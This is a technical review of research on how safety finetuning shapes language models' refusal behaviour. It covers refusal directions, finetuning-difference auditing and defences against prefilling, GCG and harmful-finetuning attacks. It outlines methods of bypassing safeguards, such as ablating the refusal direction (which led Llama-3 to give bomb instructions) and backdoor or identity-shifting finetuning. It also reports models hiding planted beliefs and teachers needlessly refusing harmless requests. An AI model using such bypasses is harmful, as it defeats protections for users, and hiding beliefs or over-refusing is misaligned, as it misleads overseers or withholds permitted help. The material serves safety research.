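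Both figures come from the same model, before any further finetuning. The gap of 16 is between two prompts, so it can't be evidence of what safety finetuning changes. The direction of the change is unsurprising, since the search program was optimising this number. The result is still useful because it shows that a refusal can become about 10 million times more probable without appearing in the output.

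Breaking the sentence into parts shows where the rise comes from. The probabilities below are geometric means, converted from the average log-probabilities that Wang, Hu and colleagues report.

| Part of the refusal | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" as the first token | 1 in 111,000 | 25% | × 28,000 |
| "can't" after "I" | 1 in 42,000 | 1.1% | × 450 |
| "fulfill that request." after "I can't" | 10.6% | 8.4% | × 0.8 |
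| Whole sentence | 1 in 44 billion | 1 in 4,300 | × 10 million |

All of the increase in probability is in the words "I can't". The rest of the sentence was already fairly likely to follow them. Similarly, forcing the opening words of a response was usually enough to make a pretrained base model refuse.

The one-token measure would be badly misleading here, because "I" has risen from a probability near zero to about 25%, but "can't" follows it only about 1% of the time. Some of the other replies that start with "I" may refuse in different words, although phrase matching found no refusals in the model's actual responses. Others may ask for missing information. For example, one rewritten prompt asks about the differences between "these two malicious computer programs" without naming them, and a sensible reply could begin "I need to know which two". That would fit Kainan and Zychlinski's finding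 that incomplete requests resemble refused ones.

The sentence measure rises with the rate of visible refusals on the rewritten prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared four sets of 100 prompts, each set rewritten to a different degree. As the average log-probability per token rose from −1.19 to −0.89, −0.58 and −0.26, the share of visible refusals rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%. All four sets came from the same kind of search, so the relationship may be weaker for prompts that people write.

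Even an unambiguous first token can be a poor guide to the text after it. In a 2024 study of multiple-choice questions, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the option letter with the highest first-token probability can differ from the option the model gives in its written answer. If a model is likely to begin with "The" or "Sure", the ranking of "A" against "B" describes replies it would rarely give. The same problem applies to the digits that Long and colleagues used to measure refusal, and it is one reason their measure matched actual refusals only moderately. A first-token measure needs checking against sampled responses, at least on part of the data.

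### The refusal direction

A model computes token probabilities in its last step. Arditi and colleagues looked for what controls refusal in the hidden states, which the model computes earlier. Burdisso and colleagues reproduced this method on Llama-3 8B Instruct and described its steps.

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At one layer, record the hidden state at one of the formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply.
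2. Average the hidden states over each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a candidate direction, *r*.
3. Repeat this for other layers and formatting tokens, and keep the direction that has the strongest effect on refusal.

To remove the direction, the program takes away the part of every hidden state *x* that lies along it. To induce refusals, it adds the direction at the layer it came from:

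$$\text{remove: } x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x) \qquad \text{add: } x' = x + r$$

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (0, 5). Removing the direction from *x* gives (3, 0), and adding *r* to *x* gives (3, 9). Both operations leave the first number unchanged, which could stand for everything else the model is computing.

Arditi and colleagues found that, without any finetuning, removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. In Burdisso and colleagues' example, Llama-3 with the direction removed began to give instructions for making a bomb. This is causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the hidden states and observed what the model wrote.

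It also suggests why refusal-opening tokens tend to rise together. A model computes each token's logit from the last hidden state *h* by multiplying it with a list of weights for that token, *w*. Ignoring a rescaling step, adding *c* times the direction to that state changes the logit of token *t* by

$$\Delta z_t = c\,(w_t \cdot r)$$

One change inside the model can therefore raise the probabilities of "I", "Sorry" and "Unable" and lower that of "Sure", all by different amounts. The log-probability ratios of thousands of tokens could all depend on the single number *c*.

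We can't infer from the token probabilities what changed inside the model. Suppose finetuning raised the probability of "Sorry" from 5% to 40% on a harmful request. It may have made the early layers better at recognising harm, increased activation along the refusal direction on every request, or raised the output weights for "Sorry". All three could give the same probabilities on that request, but they would have different effects on a harmless request that sounds dangerous, on a paraphrase, or after a prefilled answer.

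A large difference at "Sorry" in the first position shows where the effect of finetuning becomes visible, but not which part of the network produces it. To find that out, an experimenter could copy one layer's hidden states from the safety-finetuned model into the original and see whether it refuses. A similar experiment, described in the LessWrong post on base models, added a chat model's refusal direction to the corresponding base model. SafeDecoding reports no such experiment on its pairs of models.

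The refusal direction, like Yin and colleagues' probe, comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. It could therefore combine recognising harm with deciding to refuse, even though changing it reliably changes refusal.

### Amplifying the difference to find unwanted behavior

The same subtraction can help reveal unknown changes from finetuning, such as a harmful behavior too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Logit-diff amplification applies the log rule to the model before and after finetuning, with α above 1, to make such behavior appear more often. Aranguri and McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, described the method in 2025, and Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on it.

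Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that the hard part is choosing α. If the revealing tokens are very improbable, the α needed to make them appear in the output may be so large that the text stops making sense.

For example, suppose finetuning raises the probability of a revealing token from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, while the most likely token stays at 50%. Under the log rule, the revealing token matches the most likely token at α = 3.85. But suppose finetuning also raises a meaningless token from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. That token matches the most likely token at α = 2.9, and by α = 3.85 it has about 700 times the weight of either of the others, so the model would produce nonsense before it revealed anything.

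### Reading the difference without generating text

Diff Mining avoids this problem by running both models on the same existing text, normally a sample of web pages, instead of having them generate text. It then compares their predictions at each position.

1. For every token *v* in the vocabulary, it computes the difference between the finetuned model's logit and that of the model before finetuning.
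2. It notes the *K* tokens whose logits have risen most at that position.
3. It counts how often each token makes this list over all positions, and reports the *K* most frequent.

$$s(v) = \#\{\text{positions where } v \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest rises}\}$$

Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and a *K* of 100. Only the ranking of the differences matters, so a token can score highly without ever being likely to appear.

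One example is a small Qwen3 model finetuned on documents containing false facts about baking. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by 19. In the middle of an unrelated news story, that might raise the probability of "cake" from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 530,000. Nobody would notice this from reading the model's output, but it is easy to detect when it recurs at nearly every position.

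The most demanding test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score responses during training. The copy had been trained further to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the 100 largest rises at 12.5% of positions, compared with about 0.1% or less for a token picked at random. The top tokens also depended on the text used. With multilingual text they included many words for colours, matching a belief about answers in Spanish, and with maths problems they included "odds", matching a belief about how to write probabilities.

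Tokens like these only give an auditor leads. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, was near the top of the list, but the planted belief was that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code. An auditor would still have to work that out by questioning the model. The list also included "for", "in" and several single digits. Kocher and colleagues already knew the planted beliefs when they matched tokens to them. In a fairer test on the baking models, an AI agent had to guess what the finetuning was about. It did better with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from an earlier method based on hidden states, even when two thirds of the finetuning data was ordinary text.

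Other results show that the tail of the distribution can contain information about a model's training. One model had trained only on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats, and its top tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another had learned never to output the word "smile", and its top tokens included "selfies" and "emojis".

Tokens related to pornography also became more probable in many models whose finetuning data included ordinary web text. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training may have suppressed these tokens and that training on broad text brought them back. If so, safety training also affects the probabilities of words other than those that open a refusal.

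Diff Mining needs access to the token probabilities of two models with the same vocabulary, so it could be used on SafeDecoding's pairs of models. It could list the tokens that finetuning on refusals makes more likely, both on harmful requests and on similarly worded harmless ones, though Kocher and colleagues didn't test it on a model finetuned this way.

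## Training experiments: moving or confining the difference

If safety training mainly changes the opening of a response because example refusals start there, then training on examples that refuse later should shift the change to later in the response and make the model harder to attack at that point. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also ran the reverse experiment, finetuning the model while keeping its predictions for the first few tokens from changing.

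### Refusals that start late

For the first experiment they collected 256 harmful requests. The original model wrote a refusal of each, and a jailbroken copy wrote a harmful answer. A training example joins the request *x*, the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer *h*, and the refusal *r*, so the response starts on step 1 and then breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request". Half of the time *k* is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimises

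$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful beginning, without rewarding the model for writing that beginning. The second term, in which *x′* is a harmless instruction and *y′* is the original model's answer to it, discourages other changes to the model.

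After this training, the KL divergence from the pretrained base model was much higher than before at the later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success fell as follows.

| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
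| Worst response over many decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The prefilled answers came from a different model than the ones used in training and responded to different requests, so the trained model had learned more than how to break off the specific answers it trained on. But all the prefills were within the range of lengths it had seen in training.

The training was less effective against GCG. Qi and colleagues searched for new strings against the trained model and report the three most successful of ten runs, which makes this a demanding test. GCG still succeeds nearly a fifth of the time, even though the trained model almost always recovers from a forced opening, so GCG's strings probably do more than make the model start by agreeing.

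The model's general quality fell slightly. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%, though such instructions are a poor test for needless refusals.

Late refusals were fairly easy to remove. Finetuning on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised attack success to 88.9% on the original model and to 55.2% on the one trained to refuse late.

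### Holding the first five tokens still

The second experiment is a defence against that kind of finetuning. It replaces the usual training loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \rho_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and ρ is the factor by which finetuning has raised the token's probability above the original chat model's. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, where the loss multiplies each token's usual contribution by

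$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, ρ is 1 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary finetuning. When a token becomes ten times as probable, its weight falls to 0.89 if β is 0.1, 0.48 if β is 0.5, and 0.02 if β is 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. After a tenfold rise in probability, training therefore almost stops for tokens two to five but continues nearly as usual for later tokens.

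They also warmed up the learning rate, raising it gradually over the first ten steps so that the model would not lose its refusals before the constraint took effect. The table separates the two measures. In "identity shifting", the finetuning data teaches the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent. In the backdoor attack, the model learns to answer harmful requests when they contain a trigger phrase. Samsum is a harmless summarisation dataset.

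| Finetuning data (attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

The paper mainly compares the first and last columns, and it attributes most of the improvement to the constraint. That is right for the harmful examples and the backdoor. For Samsum, warm-up alone produces nearly all of the improvement, and against identity shifting, neither warm-up nor the constraint helps much alone.

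Varying β gives better evidence that position matters. With β at 0.1 for every token, finetuning on harmful examples raised attack success to 86.2%. Raising β for only the first five tokens reduced this to 4.6%. A β of 2 for every token reduced it further, to 0.5%, but interfered with some harmless tasks. The model still learned to write database queries, but after finetuning on GSM8K it solved 2.1% of the problems instead of 37.4%. A uniform β of 0.5 gave 7.2% attack success and 34.8% on GSM8K, so concentrating the constraint on the first tokens is only modestly better than spreading it evenly.

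This only protects a model if its owner controls the finetuning, for example through a paid finetuning service. Anyone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss.

### Training on fifty tokens

Restricting a change to certain positions can still change the probability of every word in the vocabulary at those positions. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) restrict the training to certain words instead. They argue that only a few tokens in a model's output matter for safety, and that training on the others merely damages the model's abilities.

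Their method uses on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes responses and learns to match a "teacher" model's token probabilities on them. Both start as copies of the same chat model.

1. To make the teacher, they add the refusal direction to the hidden states at one layer, at every token.
2. The teacher answers 160 harmless instructions eight times each. At each of the first few tokens, the program ranks the vocabulary by the log-probability ratio between the teacher and the original model.
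3. The 200 highest-ranked tokens at each position get one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall form the list of "safety tokens".
4. The student writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts. Training adjusts its probabilities for the listed tokens only.

As in Diff Mining, a very large log ratio counts as one vote, the same as a moderate one, so a few extreme values can't dominate the ranking.

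The teacher is safe because it refuses almost everything, including 96.5% to 100% of 805 everyday instructions. When asked who Larry Page is, one version replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities. Another warned that cleaning a showerhead could harm the user's health. The list of tokens therefore comes from refusals of harmless requests. The method compares harmful requests with harmless ones only when it extracts the refusal direction, using 160 of each.

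The loss at each position is the usual KL sum cut down to the list *S*:

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

Summing the KL terms over only part of the vocabulary doesn't give a KL divergence, and the sum isn't lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The term for a single token is lowest when the student's probability is the teacher's divided by *e*. If the teacher assigns "I" a probability of 90%, the loss pulls the student towards 33%.

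Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the listed probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the sum a true divergence over the list. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut average attack success further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but lowered general ability by three points. They explain that the rescaled loss no longer limits how much total probability shifts to the listed tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

### Openings and explanations

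The list depends on how many tokens of each refusal the program examines. With only the first token, it consists of words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With the first seven tokens on Qwen2.5-7B, explanatory words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" move to the top. Li and colleagues conclude that the longer list lets the model understand safety at the level of meaning. But these words come from a teacher that describes harmless things as harmful, so they may just be words that usually appear shortly after a refusal begins.

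The list also depends on which model writes the responses. When the original Llama-3-8B wrote them instead of the teacher, the list filled with line breaks. Training on that list raised attack success on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1% to 75%, because the model learned to insert blank paragraphs where it used to refuse. A large log-probability ratio marks where two models differ on a particular text, and the difference can be in formatting.

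### Are safety tokens sparse?

The table compares each model before and after SafeSteer. The first column averages attack success over seven sets of harmful requests, and the second gives attack success on one of those sets, SORRY-Bench. Ability is the average of five tests of knowledge, instruction following, maths and coding. The last column gives refusals of the 805 everyday instructions, identified by matching phrases.

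| Model | Attack success, average | SORRY-Bench | Ability | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 6.8% → 5.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 19.3% → 7.3% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 19.6% → 18.9% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 17.3% → 17.1% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

(The seven published rates for Qwen2.5-7B after training actually average 1.60%, which doesn't change the picture.)

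Training on 50 tokens worked on Qwen but did almost nothing to Llama-3-8B. It should have worked on both families if those tokens carry nearly all of a model's safety behaviour. Llama-3-8B had little left to gain on most of the tests, but it had as much room to improve on SORRY-Bench as Qwen2.5-7B. BFPO, a rival method that trains on far more data, got it down to 12.5% there. The teacher wasn't the obstacle either, since attacks on the Llama-3-8B teacher never succeeded.

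One difference is the learning rate, which was ten times lower for the Llama models. Training takes only 25 updates (100 prompts in batches of four), so Llama-3-8B may have changed too little. Refusals of everyday instructions fit this explanation, since they roughly doubled on the two Qwen models, where attack success fell most, and hardly changed on the Llama models. But in the accident with the line breaks, a similar procedure changed Llama-3-8B drastically, which is a reason to doubt the explanation, at least if the learning rate was the same.

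Neither the gap nor the success on Qwen therefore settles whether the claim of sparsity is true. A direct test would train on the whole vocabulary with everything else unchanged and compare attack success. Li and colleagues ran that version but report only its maths and coding scores, which were 0.4 to 3.9 points lower than with restricted tokens on all four models. This supports the narrower claim that restricting the tokens protects abilities.

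Even a good result on that test would show only that 50 tokens are enough to steer a model. The update still changes weights that affect the whole vocabulary. MULI found information about harmful requests spread over thousands of tokens that the model would almost never write, so far fewer tokens are enough to cause a refusal than carry signs of one.

The Qwen results also raise the question of whether the increase in refusals is specific to harmful requests. The odds of refusing a harmful request roughly tripled on both models, and the odds of refusing an everyday instruction roughly doubled. The second estimate is based on few responses (refusals rose from 11 to 22 on Qwen2.5-7B), and XSTest would be a harder test of whether the models refuse harmless requests.

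### Letting disagreement choose the tokens

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole vocabulary at every position, so the trainer doesn't have to choose positions or tokens in advance. The disagreement between teacher and student determines where training acts. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training.

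Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra instructions in its prompt. For harmful requests these instructions push it towards refusing, and for harmless ones towards helping. The student sees only the request. It writes a response *y* to request *q*, and training reduces

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \text{instructions}, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

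(In practice they average the divergences in both directions.) Where the two already agree, the term is close to zero and hardly affects the weights.

Before training, they measured this disagreement on 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, gave to harmful prompts. It peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. It was largest at openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting such as "Title" and a pair of asterisks. The disagreement at these tokens was well above the average for their positions, so position alone didn't explain it.

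After on-policy training, the student was closer to the teacher at these points. A model trained with ThinkSafe, which finetunes a model on safe responses it wrote in advance, stayed further from the teacher throughout the response. Fu and colleagues think this is why their method preserves reasoning better. However, the comparison favours their method, which trains the student to reduce almost exactly the quantity on the graph. Their combined results on safety and reasoning are more independent evidence. They report an advantage of 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 points on Qwen3-0.6B, with smaller gains on larger models.

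The teacher's instructions affect how safe the trained model becomes. To choose them, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate texts turned an unsafe response by the untrained model into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three texts, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models, a higher rate went with less harmful output after training. Three texts would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the result from any one model is weak evidence, but the agreement among the three gives some support for the link.

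### Moving the decision in front of the reply

Two other studies change what the model writes before it answers. *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment and a one-word decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, before its reply, and uses reinforcement learning on attacks that unfold over several messages. In the simpler version, the reward is 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known label and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise.

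The table gives results for the original model, the same model with only the new prompt, and the model after training. The figures for safe responses are averages over five sets of multi-message attacks. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | Safe responses | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% → 66.3% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 8.0% → 20.4% | 30.0% → 33.8% → 54.4% |
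| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% → 71.8% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 14.8% → 26.4% | 15.6% → 37.9% → 56.8% |

Rewarding a single word during training made the models' replies much safer. Both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, although the paper describes the rise in needless refusals as modest.

One variation confines training further by applying the gradient only to the tokens before the reply, so the model never learns directly how to word a refusal. Its replies still became safer, with somewhat more needless refusals than under full training. In another variation, the model assessed the request but wrote no decision. It was less safe than the original model against attacks by human testers, so the assessment alone evidently doesn't determine what the model will do.

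*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, whose chains of thought can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal. It first finetunes the model on 100 examples of reasoning that assesses the request, identifies and explains any malicious intent, refuses, and offers an alternative. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward an explicit safety assessment, the absence of harmful content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness.

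To protect reasoning ability, they adjust the update itself. If the gradient for safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, points partly against the gradient for reasoning tasks, *g*<sub>r</sub>, they remove the opposing part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

With *g*<sub>s</sub> = (3, −4) and *g*<sub>r</sub> = (0, 5), the adjustment gives (3, 0), which leaves reasoning unchanged to a first approximation. The adjustment confines the change to certain directions in the weights, whereas SafeSteer confines it to certain tokens. Without the adjustment, the score on a set of 500 maths problems was about 2.5 points lower.

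The share of jailbreak prompts that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B resisted rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. On a benchmark that also examines the reasoning, the share of responses with sound safety reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. With reinforcement learning that used one reward for overall safety, that share reached only 27.3%, although the final answers were just as safe.

The average rate of needless refusals over three sets of harmless requests at first rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Keeping the same training format but adding harmless examples to the data, with rewards for recognising them as harmless, lowered the average to 22.3%, while resistance to jailbreaks fell only to 95.6%.

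### What the KL curves measure

All four groups that plot a KL curve over token positions present it as evidence about where safety sits, but each compares different things.

| Study | Models compared | Text | Where the divergence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, late refusals | Trained chat model and its pretrained base model | Harmful answers by another model | At the opening and well beyond it |
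| Fu and colleagues, before training | One model with and without safety instructions | Its own responses to harmful requests | First 10 tokens, fading after 30 |
| *ShallowDefend* | Model after and before training, with the same prompt | Assessment, decision and reply | Through the assessment, highest near the decision, fading in the reply |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model after and before training | Responses to safety prompts | Throughout |

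A high value in the curve for late refusals means that training changed the model at that position, whereas a high value for a trained student in the study by Fu and colleagues means that the student has not yet learned to do what its teacher does.

Sun and colleagues interpret their sustained curve, together with a low one on general tasks, as a sign of deep safety alignment. A result in *ShallowDefend* casts doubt on this. Compared with the original model without the special prompt, its trained model also differs from the first token to the last, but so does the untrained model with the prompt. A new response format is enough to produce a sustained curve, and *SAVeR²* teaches one, so its curve may reflect safer reasoning, a different way of setting out the reasoning, or both.

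The curve for late refusals is easier to interpret because both models continue the same harmful answer, and a separate prefilling test confirms that the trained model stops giving it. A similar test on *SAVeR²* would prefill a harmful chain of thought and check whether the model recovers.

### Tokens made for refusing

In these experiments the model still refuses in ordinary words. Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, instead add a special token to the vocabulary and put it before refusals in the training data. When the model is in use, an operator sets a threshold, and the model refuses if the token's probability at the start of the response exceeds it.

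Suppose the token has a probability of 30% on a harmful request and 5% on a harmless one. With a threshold of 50%, the model answers both requests. With 20% it refuses only the harmful one, and with 3% it refuses both. This gives an operator much the same control as α does in SafeDecoding, without a second model. Such control is limited, because if the token is more probable on a harmless request than on a harmful one, no threshold will make the model refuse only the harmful one.

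*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement that declines a request from the rationale for declining. The statement can be the same for every request, so a model can learn it without learning what makes a request harmful. A rationale that fits the request is harder to produce by rote, although a model can also invent one for refusing a harmless request, as SafeSteer's teacher did with a request about a showerhead.

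Trainers can choose where a special token appears and what it does, because it has no meaning before training. They have less freedom with ordinary words, because pretraining already makes a refusal likely after "I cannot". Even so, Llama-2 learned to refuse 40 tokens into an answer from examples that did so, and *ShallowDefend*'s models learned to choose whether to refuse before the reply began. The difference is concentrated in the first few tokens, and in words like "Sorry", because of how developers have trained these models, not because of a fixed property of safety.
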